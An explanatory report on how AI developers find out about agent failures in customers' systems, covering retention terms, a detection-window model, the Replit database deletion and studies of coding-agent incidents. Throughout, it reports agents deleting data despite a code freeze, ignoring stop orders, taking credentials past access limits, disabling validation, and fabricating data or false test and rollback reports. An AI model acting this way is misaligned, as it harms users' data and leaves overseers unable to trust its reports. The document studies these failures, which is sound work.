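# How developers learn that AI agents have misbehaved in customers' private systems

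## Who can see what an AI agent does in a customer's system

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to run commands, edit files and call online services, whereas a plain chatbot only writes text. Software firms, banks and individual programmers run agents inside their own systems, on code and data closed to outsiders. Some of these agents do damage, for example by deleting a production database (the live database a business runs on), leaving an expensive cloud server running, or reporting that a test passed when they never ran it. The company that made the agent can correct the fault only once it knows about it. In a private deployment, the customer sees the agent's actions but the public does not, and the company may not know about a fault until somebody complains. How soon it finds out depends first on who holds a record of what the agent did.

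### The parties and the path of a session

Up to five parties have a stake in a session. The model developer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, trained the model. The product builder turns the model into a product, as Replit and Cursor do with their coding agents. Anthropic is both developer and builder when it sells its own coding agent, Claude Code. A cloud reseller may come between the developer and the builder and run the model on its own machines, as Amazon Web Services (AWS) does through its Bedrock service. The customer is the person or organisation in whose systems the agent works. There is often also an affected third party, such as a shopper whose order was in a database the agent deleted and who has probably never heard of the agent.

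Suppose a programmer asks an agent to remove an unused test table, and the agent's login mistakenly gives it access to the production database. The harness, which is the software around the model, sends the model the request, standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model cannot act on the database directly, so it returns a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and what to do with it. Here the tool is the command line, and the command drops the customers table. The harness runs the command, adds the database's one-line confirmation to the conversation, and sends the conversation back to the model. The model then makes another tool call or writes its closing message. Here it would write that the test table is gone. The transcript consists of the prompts, replies, tool calls and results.

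At best, the developer has a transcript and never sees the database itself. If the programmer closes the laptop just after the command runs, the result never reaches the developer, whose transcript ends with a command that may or may not have taken effect. Even a complete transcript can mislead, because the confirmation message is the same whether the table was worthless or vital.

### Four settings

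Who gets the transcript depends on where the harness runs and who runs the model. The builder may host the whole product on its own servers. The agent may run on the customer's laptop and call the developer's API, the interface programs use to send requests to a model. The customer may buy the model through a cloud platform. Or the customer may download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has published, and run it on its own systems. The terms in the table come from Anthropic's *Data usage*, which covers Claude Code, and *API and data retention*, OpenAI's API documentation, and AWS's *Data retention*, which covers Bedrock. They date from May to December 2026.

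| Setting | Who receives the transcript | Who keeps it, and for how long | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product that its builder hosts | The builder receives the whole session; the model developer receives the calls to the model | The builder, on its own terms. For their own hosted agents, Anthropic and OpenAI keep the session until the customer deletes it | The builder's staff, as its contract allows; the model developer's safety reviewers, for the calls |
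| Agent on a laptop, calling the developer's API | The laptop has everything; the developer receives prompts, model outputs and whatever results the harness sends back | The laptop: 30 days by default. Anthropic: 30 days for business accounts; for consumers 30 days, or five years if they allow training on their data. OpenAI's API: up to 30 days. Zero data retention: nothing, with exceptions | Anyone with access to the user's files; authorised staff at the developer |
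| Model bought through a cloud platform (Bedrock) | AWS, and not the model developer | AWS: nothing for models such as Claude Opus 4.8; up to 30 days for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | AWS reviewers, for models whose developer demands human review; the customer, if it keeps logs |
| Open-weight model that the customer runs | The customer alone | The customer, for as long as it chooses, which may be no time at all | The customer's staff |

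Anthropic's documents seem to conflict on how long it keeps business customers' data. *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives 30 days as an upper limit, with exceptions for legal duties and for enforcing the usage policy. Anthropic states in its developer documentation, as of December 2026, that by default it does not retain conversation content, except for its most capable models. But according to the same documentation, customers must request zero data retention from the sales team, which would be unnecessary if everyone already had it. A customer without a zero-retention contract should probably assume 30 days.

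Zero data retention is a contract term under which the developer does not store prompts and outputs after returning the response. Anthropic and OpenAI grant it to approved business customers, but Anthropic does not offer it on consumer plans. The term does not cover Claude Managed Agents, the service in which Anthropic hosts the agent's sessions, unless the customer hosts those sessions itself. Even under zero data retention, Anthropic may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag a session. It also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which automatically screen traffic for harmful use, even when it keeps none of the text.

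Since June 2026 Anthropic has designated some of its strongest models as "Covered Models", which have stricter data-retention terms. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now includes Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and the restricted Mythos versions. Either Anthropic or the cloud provider must keep these models' prompts and outputs for at least 30 days. Eligible businesses can still get zero retention on the Fable models for their internal applications, temporarily, while Anthropic introduces a scheme to store the data in the customer's own cloud account. On Bedrock this exception lasts until 31 December 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Two teams in one company can therefore have quite different records of their use of the same product because one chose a newer model.

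Two services billed by the same cloud company can differ in who gets the transcript. On Bedrock, AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that AWS alone operates, so the developer has no access to logs, prompts or completions. Anthropic also sells a separate service, Claude Platform on AWS, where it processes the data itself, as it does for Claude in Microsoft Foundry and for one of the two versions of Claude on Google Cloud. The Bedrock terms have also changed within months. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that customers had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, to be stored for 30 days with human review. By November AWS described that setting as legacy and said it shares no content with model developers.

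### The dropped table in each setting

In a hosted product, the builder has most of the evidence. It runs the harness, so it can have the command, the time and the output. If it also hosts the database, it can have the database's own logs and perhaps a backup. Replit's agent deleted a customer's production database in a product of this kind in July 2025. The model developer has only the calls to its model, filed under the builder's account, and may not be able to tell which end customer they concern. The customer has what the product displays. When the builder and the model developer are the same company, that company has all of this evidence. In Claude Code on the web, for example, Anthropic copies the customer's code to a virtual machine that it manages and passes outbound traffic through a proxy for audit logging, so a command to an outside database should also leave a record in the proxy's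 log.

When Claude Code runs on a laptop, the fullest record of a session is a plain-text file on the programmer's own disk. Anthropic also keeps any command the agent ran, and the confirmation if the harness sent it back, for as long as the account's terms provide. The usage statistics that Claude Code sends separately would be of little help, because they cover speed, reliability and patterns of use but leave out code and file paths. A dropped table would appear in them only as a command that ran without error. The database server's log, if the company keeps one, records the statement under the programmer's login, which the agent was using. For business accounts, there may be another copy in Anthropic's compliance interface, which under the December 2026 terms stores transcripts of local Claude Code sessions for six years by default, except those under zero data retention. OpenAI's counterpart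 keeps logs for 30 days, and OpenAI advises organisations that need them longer to download them continuously.

When the same programmer uses Claude Opus 4.8 through Bedrock, AWS stores nothing and Anthropic receives nothing. The customer can have Bedrock write full prompts and outputs to the customer's own storage, but that logging is off by default, according to Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · AI Practitioner*, a study guide on a personal website and so a weak authority. With Claude Fable 5, AWS keeps the transcript for up to 30 days. Anthropic, the only party able to retrain the model, has no copy in either case. Anthropic may not receive the programmer's complaint either, because Claude Code's error reports and feedback command are off by default on Bedrock. A short satisfaction survey stays on, but it records only a rating.

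If the customer runs an open-weight model on its own hardware, whatever record exists is on the customer's machines. The developer holds nothing about the deletion and may not know that this customer uses its model. (Open-weight models rented from a hosting company are a different matter, since the host then receives the calls.)

### What "out of the developer's view" can mean

When people say that a developer "cannot see" its agents in private systems, they may mean any of four things. Which one applies determines what the developer can do once a complaint comes in.

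With open-weight models and with Bedrock, the developer may never have received the transcript and must get it from the customer. In every setting, the developer also depends on the customer for facts that never entered the transcript, such as whether the customer had a backup or whether anyone minded losing the table.

The developer may have received the transcript without keeping it, as under zero data retention. Automated checks could examine the text only while it passed through the developer's servers. Afterwards, the developer can look up some classifier results but not the text itself.

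A developer may also keep the transcript, or let software process it, while barring its own staff from reading it. For some customers and models, OpenAI keeps content in encrypted logs and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can by default read the stored conversations of organisations that formerly had zero retention. A small group of approved reviewers can open them only by a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, announced in September 2026, goes further by letting the data sit in the customer's cloud account while Anthropic's systems analyse it and send warnings to the customer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for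 frontier models* (2026) describes a similar design in which OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert but none of the content, unless the customer chooses to share more.

Such automated checks look mainly for abuse. Anthropic names attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials, and an agent that drops a database table in good faith fits neither. OpenAI's examples include an agent that continues to act after its user has told it to stop, so OpenAI's system might catch some misbehaviour by the agent itself. Even then, it would be hard to find a bug from only a category and a severity.

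In the last case, the developer keeps the transcript and some of its staff could read it, but nobody does. This is the usual situation for a standard account, and the one a complaint changes most easily. When a user uses the feedback command in Claude Code, Anthropic receives the full conversation, including code, and keeps that copy for five years. On consumer plans, according to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, the company separates chats and coding sessions from the user's identity before anyone reviews them for model improvement, and does not use the personal data in them to contact people. Without a complaint, a reviewer who came across the dropped table by chance would therefore have no ready way to ask its owner what happened.

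### Agents that the customer's organisation has not found

When the customer is a company, it includes at least two parties, the employee who started the agent and the organisation that owns the database, and the organisation may not know the agent exists. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, November 2026) studies agents that staff run without approval. It cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% admitted to using AI at work against their employer's policies and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. It also cites an estimate by a security vendor, which sells products in this area, that security teams see roughly a third of their organisation's real use of AI. The survey covers AI tools in general, and neither source counts hidden agents.

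Their explanation of why agents are hard to find is more persuasive than the statistics. A company's network equipment can detect an encrypted connection but not the program that opened it, and the connection often goes to an address that unrelated services share. The equipment also misses laptops outside the office network and models that run locally. A list of installed software omits a home-made agent of a few dozen lines of code because it has no installer. Behaviour doesn't reliably identify agents either, because an ordinary installation script also holds a connection open and runs commands.

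Canale and Soulis tested this in five runs on one Windows workstation with 12 synthetic agents, 3 other AI components and 9 harmless workloads. Two rules based on behaviour alone flagged every harmless program built to act like an agent. Their own detector, which also identifies the remote service, flagged none of these programs and found every agent in most runs. However, it caught an intermittently running agent in only about one scan in three, and it misses very short-lived agents altogether. They acknowledge that the test bench is small, and real workplaces are messier.

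In the case of the dropped table, the database administrator may therefore find a deletion under a programmer's login and have no reason to suspect an AI model. The programmer knows the agent was responsible, but reporting the fault would mean admitting to having used it.

### The detection window

The detection window is the time from the first occurrence of a failure to the developer's knowing of it. Six events mark it out. The failure happens; someone notices an effect; that person blames the agent, and not a colleague or a faulty disk; someone reports it; the report arrives at the company that can act on it; and that company confirms that its agent was the cause. The window is the sum of the five waits in between:

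W = t(notice) + t(blame) + t(report) + t(arrive) + t(confirm)

The window before a developer learns of a failure starts when the first customer is affected, even if that customer never reports it. If ten customers lose a table and say nothing before an eleventh reports the same failure, the window includes the time when the ten were silent. The reporting probability, which is the chance that a single occurrence leads to a report that reaches the developer, accounts for this silence. The builder and the model developer have separate windows, because a builder may understand a fault within a day but tell the model developer weeks later, or never.

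Retention terms matter most at the confirming step, because the 30 days run from the session, not the complaint. Customers notice a missing production table quickly, while the transcript still exists. A forgotten cloud server may first show up in a monthly bill. If the customer traces that bill to the agent and complains on day 40, then by default a developer on standard terms has already deleted its copy of the transcript, and Claude Code has cleared the one on the laptop.

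## The Replit database deletion of July 2025

Replit runs a website where people build and publish apps by describing them to an AI agent. In July 2025 the agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a venture investor who founded SaaStr, an online community for software founders. Replit hosted the agent, the app and the database, but it learned of the deletion from a post on X.

### From the trial to the chief executive's reply

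Lemkin was testing whether he could build a commercial app, a front end for a database of business contacts, without a human programmer. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* counts 13 July as day 4 of the trial, so it began on 10 July, and Lemkin found the database gone on day 9, 18 July. NDTV puts the whole experiment at 12 days. Lemkin wrote about it in public almost from the start. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) mentions a blog post of 12 July, and a long series of posts on X followed.

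Lemkin called the agent deceptive on 17 July, before the deletion, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. Tom's Hardware reports that at the end of day 8 he still liked Replit for its writing and for its responses when he tried out ideas on it. He had also declared a code freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything without his explicit permission. In a later SaaStr article, Lemkin counts eleven separate warnings in capital letters.

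Lemkin's freeze was an instruction in the conversation, though Fortune (2025) described it as a protective measure that the system was in, which makes it sound like a setting. According to SaaStr's article, a true freeze is impossible to enforce within Replit's architecture. The model therefore received Lemkin's order as text, and apparently nothing in the harness blocked a command that broke it.

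On 18 July Lemkin returned to the project and found that the agent had erased the records. He says he had not realised that his app used a single database for both testing and live data. SaaStr's article puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and "1,196+" company profiles, and other reports give the same figures or round them. The Stack thought "production" a rather grand word for a quickly built test project. The loss was smaller than a shop losing its orders, for example.

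The agent then told Lemkin that he could not get the data back because Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases and the agent had destroyed every version. But on 18 July Lemkin wrote on X, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," in a post that LatestLY reproduced. Several later accounts get the recovery wrong. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor records a permanent loss of data (OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025)). *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish university blog post, quotes a magazine article that credits Replit with the recovery, whereas Fortune reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually. Lemkin's post deserves the most weight because it is the earliest account and comes from the person affected.

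Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied on X in a post that began "We saw Jason's post". He called the deletion "unacceptable", said that Replit had backups, and promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem to determine exactly what had happened. NDTV, which embedded the post, and California Insider both date it to Sunday 20 July. Masad wrote in the post that he had contacted Lemkin on Friday morning, 18 July, so Replit knew about the deletion before it replied publicly.

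### The invented records

News reports also said that the agent had filled a database with about 4,000 fictional people. Some articles, including SFist (2025), said the agent tried to hide the deletion by fabricating reports and user data, and the OECD's entry gives the same motive.

The order of events counts against this, because Lemkin complained about fake data the day before he reported the deletion. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, he said that the agent had concealed bugs by creating fake data and fake reports and had lied about a unit test, a small automatic check that one piece of code works. The fabrication had therefore begun before there was any deletion to hide. It is less certain that all 4,000 records date from that earlier period because, as The Stack pointed out, Lemkin did not publish his prompts or the full sequence of events.

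Even the phrase "concealed bugs" implies a motive that nobody has established. An agent told to make a page work, with no real records to show on it, may fill the page with made-up ones, as programmers do with sample data, and then report that the page works. The customer is misled either way, but a developer would fix this fault differently from deliberate concealment. SaaStr's article accuses the agent of trying to conceal the deletion, but the only false statement it describes from after the deletion is the one about rollback.

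### What Replit changed, and how quickly

Replit announced a security overhaul within 72 hours, for which SaaStr's article praises it, but the changes themselves took longer to arrive. The dates below come from NDTV's copy of Masad's post, from *July 2025 Summaries* (2025) on Plushcap, a site that condenses company blogs, and from Replit's release notes, including *August 1, 2025* (2025). The last date comes from a Replit help page, *Fix a published app using a shared database*.

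| Date | Change | Days after 18 July 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July 2025 | Masad announces separate databases and a planning-only mode | 2 | NDTV |
| 21 July 2025 | Separate development and production databases, in beta and for new apps only | 3 | Plushcap |
| 1 August 2025 | The agent can consult Replit's documentation; a new screen distinguishes the two databases | 14 | Replit |
| 8 August 2025 | Rollback suggestions | 21 | Replit |
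| 5 September 2025 | Plan mode, for questions and planning | 49 | Replit |
| 8 June 2026 | Planned shutdown of older databases that some copied apps still shared | 325 | Replit |

Separating the databases deals most directly with what happened to Lemkin, because the agent works on a development copy and its mistakes there don't affect the live data. Replit had already promised this in a May 2025 post on safe vibe coding, which, according to Plushcap's summary, introduced the separation of development and production databases. Lemkin's app, begun about two months later, still used one database for both purposes. The incident probably hurried the feature's release, since Masad wrote that the team had worked on it around the weekend.

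Other customers were still exposed for some time after 21 July. In the Replit forum thread *Development Database?*, one user wrote that the label "Development Database" had appeared on a database holding real users' data. In *How to get PRODUCTION database?*, another wrote that he had built an app for his workplace in July 2025 but could find only a development database, so he signed up for a separate one elsewhere. The protection was stronger by 2026, and according to Replit's documentation, the agent can now view most apps' production data only through a read-only copy.

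The rollback feature needed less work because it already existed. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) described it in May 2025 for Neon, the company that supplied Replit's databases. Each checkpoint, or saved version of an app, included both code and data, and a customer could restore both in one step. The agent, however, had no access to the feature's documentation, and Replit's main repair was to give it that access. Plushcap's summary of Replit's 29 July post overstates the change by listing checkpoints and rollback among the new features.

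Restoring a database has since become a little more complicated. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback now leaves the database unchanged unless the customer selects an extra option, and even then it restores only the development database. A customer who loses production data has to follow a separate procedure. This is a reasonable tradeoff for keeping the development and production databases separate, but Masad's promise of a one-click restore no longer applies to a case like Lemkin's.

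Plan mode lets a customer discuss changes with the agent without any risk to the project. Lemkin had wanted this during the freeze, when he had questions but didn't want new code. SaaStr's article expresses doubt that plan mode is a true freeze, which seems fair if the customer has to leave it before any work can resume.

### The records Replit already held

Soto's description also shows how much evidence Replit had. Neon tracked every change to the data and typically kept the history for up to seven days. Each checkpoint also stored the agent's memory at that moment. Because Replit ran the harness, the agent's commands passed through Replit's systems. On 18 July, Replit could very likely have reconstructed the data before and after the deletion, the command that caused it, and at least part of the conversation that led up to it.

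Of the four ways an agent can be out of a developer's view, this case best fits the one where the company holds the record and nobody looks at it. Some doubt remains because Replit does not appear to have said publicly whether an automatic check flagged the deletion, or how freely its staff could read customers' sessions. But Masad began his reply by referring to Lemkin's post, and he promised a postmortem to establish what had happened. If Replit's own monitoring had caught the deletion, the company would probably have said so.

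Lemkin's agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack. It is not publicly known whether Replit told Anthropic about the case or whether Anthropic learned of it from the news.

Replit's detection window, measured from when Lemkin lost his data, was very short. He noticed the missing records when he returned to the project, had no reason to suspect anything but the agent, and posted about it immediately. Masad contacted him on the Friday morning and publicly confirmed the agent's role by Sunday. The five waits totaled two or three days.

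However, Lemkin may not have been the first customer affected, in which case the window opened before 18 July. Any earlier customer whose agent worked directly on live data ran the same risk. Replit does not appear to have said whether any of them lost data, or whether it searched its records to find out. Plushcap's summary of the 29 July post mentions only Lemkin's case. By contrast, on 13 July Replit told customers that a pricing error two days earlier had affected around 6% of its paying users, and it gave them refunds and credits.

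Overcharges are easier to count than unwanted deletions. A charge can be checked against the correct price, but a command that wipes a table looks the same whether or not the customer asked for it. Neon's data history would also have covered only about the past week. To find older cases, Replit would have had to search stored sessions for large deletions and read the conversations around them, or ask the customers. This would have been laborious but possible, since Replit hosted the whole product.

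### The same failure without an audience

If the agent had wiped the database of a customer with no followers, such as someone who keeps a small club's membership list in a Replit app, it would also have falsely told her that rollback was impossible. She might have believed it, begun retyping the list, and come across the restore feature some weeks later. By then the data would have been permanently lost, because she had believed the agent and the history went back only about seven days.

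If she tried the rollback anyway, she would have had her list back within minutes. Replit would then have been less likely to hear about the fault, since a customer who has lost nothing has little reason to write to the company. Its systems would have recorded a deletion and then a restore, but only someone who looked for that pattern would have learned anything from it.

Lemkin's situation differed in almost every way. He had spent about 100 hours on the trial and was already describing it publicly each day to an audience of software founders and investors. His report reached the chief executive without going through a support desk, and news outlets in several countries picked it up. He also had reason to keep going after he got the data back, because he was writing about the experience. SFist reported that he was still using Replit as of 26 July and praising its "mega improvements".

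The builder heard of the deleted database within a day, but the customer was prominent and the failure was visible, so this case doesn't establish that builders usually hear so quickly. Other customers must be less likely to report a deletion, though this case is not enough to estimate by how much.

### What the agent's "confession" is worth

Much of the press coverage relies on the agent's own account. In reply to Lemkin, it wrote that it had "panicked", made "a catastrophic error in judgment" and violated his trust. Readers could easily mistake this for a witness's statement.

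A language model produces such a reply like any other, by generating text likely to follow the conversation so far. It does not look up a stored record of why it wrote an earlier command the way it did. If the command and its result are still in the conversation, the reply can describe them correctly. But many harnesses shorten the conversation in long sessions to save space, and the model may then have only a summary.

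Lemkin's question also shaped the answer. According to Tom's Hardware, he asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The question already contains the deletion, the missing permission and the freeze, so a reply that agrees with it is not independent evidence of any of them. If he had asked why the database administrator had deleted the records, he might have received an equally fluent explanation.

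Some of the agent's statements are more useful than others because they can be checked. An investigator can compare the number of lost records with the last checkpoint, and can see from the transcript whether the agent had instructions to change nothing. No log could confirm or refute that the agent "panicked". SaaStr's article says that the trigger was empty query results, which would appear in the session's record and which a developer could reproduce.

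Of the agent's statements, Lemkin tested the one about rollback, and it was false. The agent need not have intended to deceive anyone. It could not read Replit's documentation, which according to The Stack already described how to roll back a database. In many database systems, a deletion without a backup is final, so a model that knew about databases in general but nothing about this product could plausibly have answered "impossible". The agent generated its account of its own motives in the same way, and there is even less evidence to check that account against.

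The agent's self-report still had some use. Lemkin learned from it at once that the agent was responsible, and Replit could have used it to find the right session. But by Lemkin's account, the same agent had given him false reports about its tests a day earlier, which hid faults from him. A developer that relied on its agent's reports would have learned of the deletion but missed the failed tests. Replit's session records could show which of the agent's statements were true, but the company does not appear to have published them or the full postmortem that Masad promised.

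## How customers come to notice a failure

Jason Lemkin noticed the missing records as soon as he went back to his project, because his app had no records left to display. Agents also make mistakes that leave everything apparently in order, and a customer can go months without noticing one. In known cases, t(notice), the first wait in the detection window, ranges from under two minutes to six months.

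### Visible and silent failures

Customers notice some failures immediately because they see the damage. Sebastien Guillemot, a software developer, lost his home directory in August 2026 after asking Claude for a script to clear up the temporary files that agents leave behind. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the agent tested whether the script would refuse to delete the home directory. The check correctly marked the directory as dangerous, but the test's cleanup step reused the same variable name and deleted the real directory. Guillemot stopped the process while it was running, too late to save the directory. He later recovered most of the data from other records.

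Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, also noticed the failure while the damage was still happening. In February 2026, an agent with access to her Gmail account began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails and continued after she told it to stop, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*.

After a silent failure, everything still appears to work. The agent may have rented a server ten times too large, switched off a check that was blocking it, or reported a test that it never ran. The customer discovers the problem only when something else reveals it, such as a bill, an audit or a breakdown.

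How quickly a customer notices that an agent has deleted data can depend on how often they use that data. If an agent drops the orders table of a busy shop, the next order fails and the owner knows within minutes. The loss of a table of old tax records that an accountant opens once a year may go unnoticed for months.

### What users have reported on GitHub

Users can publicly report problems with software by filing issues on GitHub, where many projects keep their code. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 16,586 issues from the GitHub pages of 13 AI coding systems, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on each issue, leaving 789 candidates. The first author and two other annotators then read the candidates and removed setup errors, feature requests and bugs that had done no harm. The remaining 547 were confirmed safety failures, meaning unintended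 harm during ordinary work, with no attacker involved.

Of the 547 failures, 326 were rated 4 or 5 on a severity scale from 1 to 5. The 150 rated 5, or critical, did immediate and irreversible harm, and the 176 rated 4, or high, were severe but recoverable with a lot of manual work. More than 65% of the failures happened while the agent was fixing bugs or doing setup and configuration, which require it to change things.

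The counts below overlap because one issue can carry several labels. Al Hasan and Biswas labelled what went wrong, not how the user found out, so the last column shows only what their definitions suggest about this.

| Label | Issues | Meaning | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | 221 | The agent ignores an explicit instruction | Reading the changes, or a breakdown |
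| Destructive operation | 134 | It deletes data, code or system files without authorisation | The next use of whatever is missing |
| Authorization bypass | 100 | It gets round access controls or permission limits | Reading the commands or an access log |
| Deception | 86 | It claims to have done or investigated something, with no evidence that it did | Checking the claim |
| Fabrication | 53 | It also produces false evidence, such as an invented test log | Comparing the evidence with an independent record |
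| False assurance | 50 | It presents flawed or unverified work in a confident tone that discourages checking | An audit, or a breakdown |

Al Hasan and Biswas use "deception" for a pattern that a reader can observe in an agent's output, and they state that they are not making a claim about the model's intent. An agent that writes "I have reverted the file" without having done so is deceptive in this sense, whatever led the model to write it. But elsewhere in the paper they write that agents make false claims "to mask" their failures, which is a claim about motive that their evidence can't support.

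Deception, fabrication and false assurance together account for 189 labels. The paper counts these as 189 incidents, but an issue with an invented log probably also contains a false claim, so there may be fewer separate issues. Even so, in a large minority of the reported failures, the user had to find out both that something was wrong and that the agent's account of it was wrong.

Users noticed most destructive operations easily, though some took a while. In one issue, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code during an eight-hour session and added 555 lines that didn't work. Authorization bypasses are harder to see. An agent that reads a file outside its permitted folder doesn't change the file, so the user learns of it only from the list of commands. In a related case, which Al Hasan and Biswas classify as security blindness, a user asked an agent to find out why a web service was returning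 an authorization error. The agent searched the user's machine for credentials, took them from a settings file and put them into a request. Many users would have been pleased if the request had worked, even though it exposed the credentials in an outside service's logs.

Flawed code can go unnoticed longer than any other failure. One agent presented code as ready for production although it contained 16 serious weaknesses that let an attacker insert commands into a database. Such code seems to work normally until someone audits or attacks it. Another agent resolved a type-mismatch error by commenting out the validation logic and leaving a note to restore it. An app changed this way runs more smoothly than before because nothing rejects bad data, and problems start when bad data arrives.

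### The Azure database

The clearest silent failure in the collection concerns Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. A user asked Claude Code to set up the infrastructure for a development dataset of only 35 megabytes. The agent did not check the size of the data, the prices or what the user already had. It created an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month, added web-hosting and storage accounts that duplicated existing ones, and gave no warning. Six months later the user received a bill for $2,400 for an environment that should have cost about $30. The database accounts for $2,250, and the duplicates could explain the rest.

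Nothing had failed technically. Azure created what the agent requested without errors, and an oversized database answers queries at least as well as a small one. The agent had never looked up the price, so it gave the user no warning. A careful reader of the transcript who knew what the pricing tier cost could have caught the mistake on the first day from the tier's name.

The evidence was in the customer's own cloud account the whole time. Azure normally charges by the month, and it isn't clear why no one questioned the earlier charges. They may have gone to someone other than the person who ran the agent. A company's finance department would see $375 for a database among many other charges and have no reason to find it odd.

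A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a customer looks at the bill every T days and recognises the problem with probability p each time. On average, half an interval passes before the first look, and every look that misses the problem adds another full interval, which gives

average t(notice) = T × (1/p − 1/2)

A customer who is billed monthly and always spots the problem takes 15 days on average to notice a failure. If the customer has only a one-in-six chance of spotting it each month, the average rises to 165 days. Checking twice as often halves the wait, and sending the bill to someone twice as likely to recognise the mistake roughly halves it too. The formula underestimates the wait because it assumes that each check is independent of the last, when a person who has accepted a charge once tends to accept it again.

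By the time the Azure user complained, any transcript kept for the usual 30 days would have been gone for five months.

Al Hasan and Biswas labelled only two of the 547 issues as overprovisioning, meaning that the agent had bought too much capacity. They also counted 48 issues with a financial loss and attributed most of these to overprovisioning, which seems inconsistent with the count of two. Either way, the number of issues is a poor measure of how often agents buy too much, because a user whose bill rises by $20 a month may never look into it, and one who does may blame the cloud provider's prices.

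### What users object to during a session

GitHub issues usually concern failures bad enough to be worth writing up, so conversations between users and agents are a better source for everyday failures. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories (project folders containing code and its history). Developers had published the session logs through two tools that record coding sessions. About 12,200 sessions took place in a code editor and the rest on the command line, where people tend to give the agent larger jobs.

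Tang and colleagues counted cases of "misalignment", meaning breakdowns between the user and the agent, with no implication of hidden goals. They included a breakdown only if the user pushed back or corrected the agent in the conversation. The language model GPT-5.4 read each session and proposed 29,896 episodes, then made a second pass and removed those that the quoted evidence did not support, leaving 16,118. Two human experts checked a random 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

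The episodes fall into seven forms. An episode can show more than one, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Form | Share of episodes | An example from the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Violating the developer's constraint | 38.33% | Turning a small change to one database column into a full migration |
| Misreading what the developer meant | 26.95% | Building an endlessly scrolling page when the user apparently wanted page buttons |
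| Inaccurate self-reporting | 22.58% | Confirming that a feature was complete when the database lacked a column it needed |
| Faulty implementation | 17.82% | Adding a test that expected the wrong year |
| Wrong diagnosis of the project | 11.56% | Insisting that files named in a build error did not exist in the project |
| Overreach | 10.20% | Changing the shape of all the slides when the user had asked why one was landscape |
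| Malformed commands | 2.87% | Using a command separator that the user's version of PowerShell rejects |

In most of the examples that Tang and colleagues publish, the user objects in the next message, so t(notice) for this kind of failure is a matter of minutes if the user is present. In 90.50% of episodes the user lost only time, effort or trust. The agent damaged the project or its surroundings in 1,372 episodes, about 8.5%, and the damage was hard to reverse in only 11 of these. In one of the 11, an agent's changes to a cloud configuration destroyed the accounts of a service's existing users, and the agent then proposed further changes that would have done the same again.

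These failures were far milder than those reported on GitHub, where three in five were high or critical in severity. The two studies used different severity scales, but most of the gap probably comes from where the researchers looked, because few people file a public issue over a minor misunderstanding, such as an agent misreading the word "pagination".

Only 1,504 episodes had a resolution visible in the log. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the user complained, and in 2.99% it corrected itself unprompted. The method nearly guarantees that the second figure is low, because when an agent notices and repairs an error before the user says anything, there is no pushback and so usually no episode. The figure therefore doesn't show that agents almost never catch their own mistakes.

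Tang and colleagues also found that failure episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Part of the fall may come from a shift toward command-line sessions, which cluster late in the period and had 0.051 episodes per message, against 0.132 in code editors. As a share of episodes, wrong diagnoses, overreach and faulty code declined, while constraint violations and inaccurate self-reports grew.

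The growth in constraint violations is well supported, since it appears both in editors and on the command line. The trend in inaccurate self-reports is weaker. Their share rose overall and in each setting, but neither rise within a setting was statistically significant. Because the total fell, a larger share doesn't necessarily mean that agents make more false reports than before; coding errors may have declined faster. The change in proportions still matters to customers, because broken code tends to produce an error message and a false report of success does not.

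### How the agent's own report shortens or lengthens the wait

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his files in 103 seconds. He was using it to repair software for analysing stock-option prices, and had told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of eleven repair jobs went well. The eleventh required a fresh test copy of the project, so the agent wrote a script to delete the old one. The old copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another location, in this case the live files. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, the script's safeguard for linked folders did not cover the directories nested below them. The script deleted 55,550 files in total, including about 7,300 that it was meant to delete.

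The agent then wrote to him, "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something," and described the damage. This is one person's account, from a Reddit post that its author has since deleted. An archived copy exists, and InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian news report of 29 September, links to the original thread.

Craig would soon have found the loss without the message, but perhaps not immediately. The script had also destroyed the stored contents in Git, the tool that keeps a project's earlier versions, but left its index intact, so Git could still list the names of thousands of files that it could no longer restore. The agent's message also identified the cause of the loss, which reduced t(blame), the second wait in the window, to zero. Its warning to stop was useful because a computer generally keeps the contents of a deleted file until it needs the space, so a user who stops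 working at once has a better chance with recovery software.

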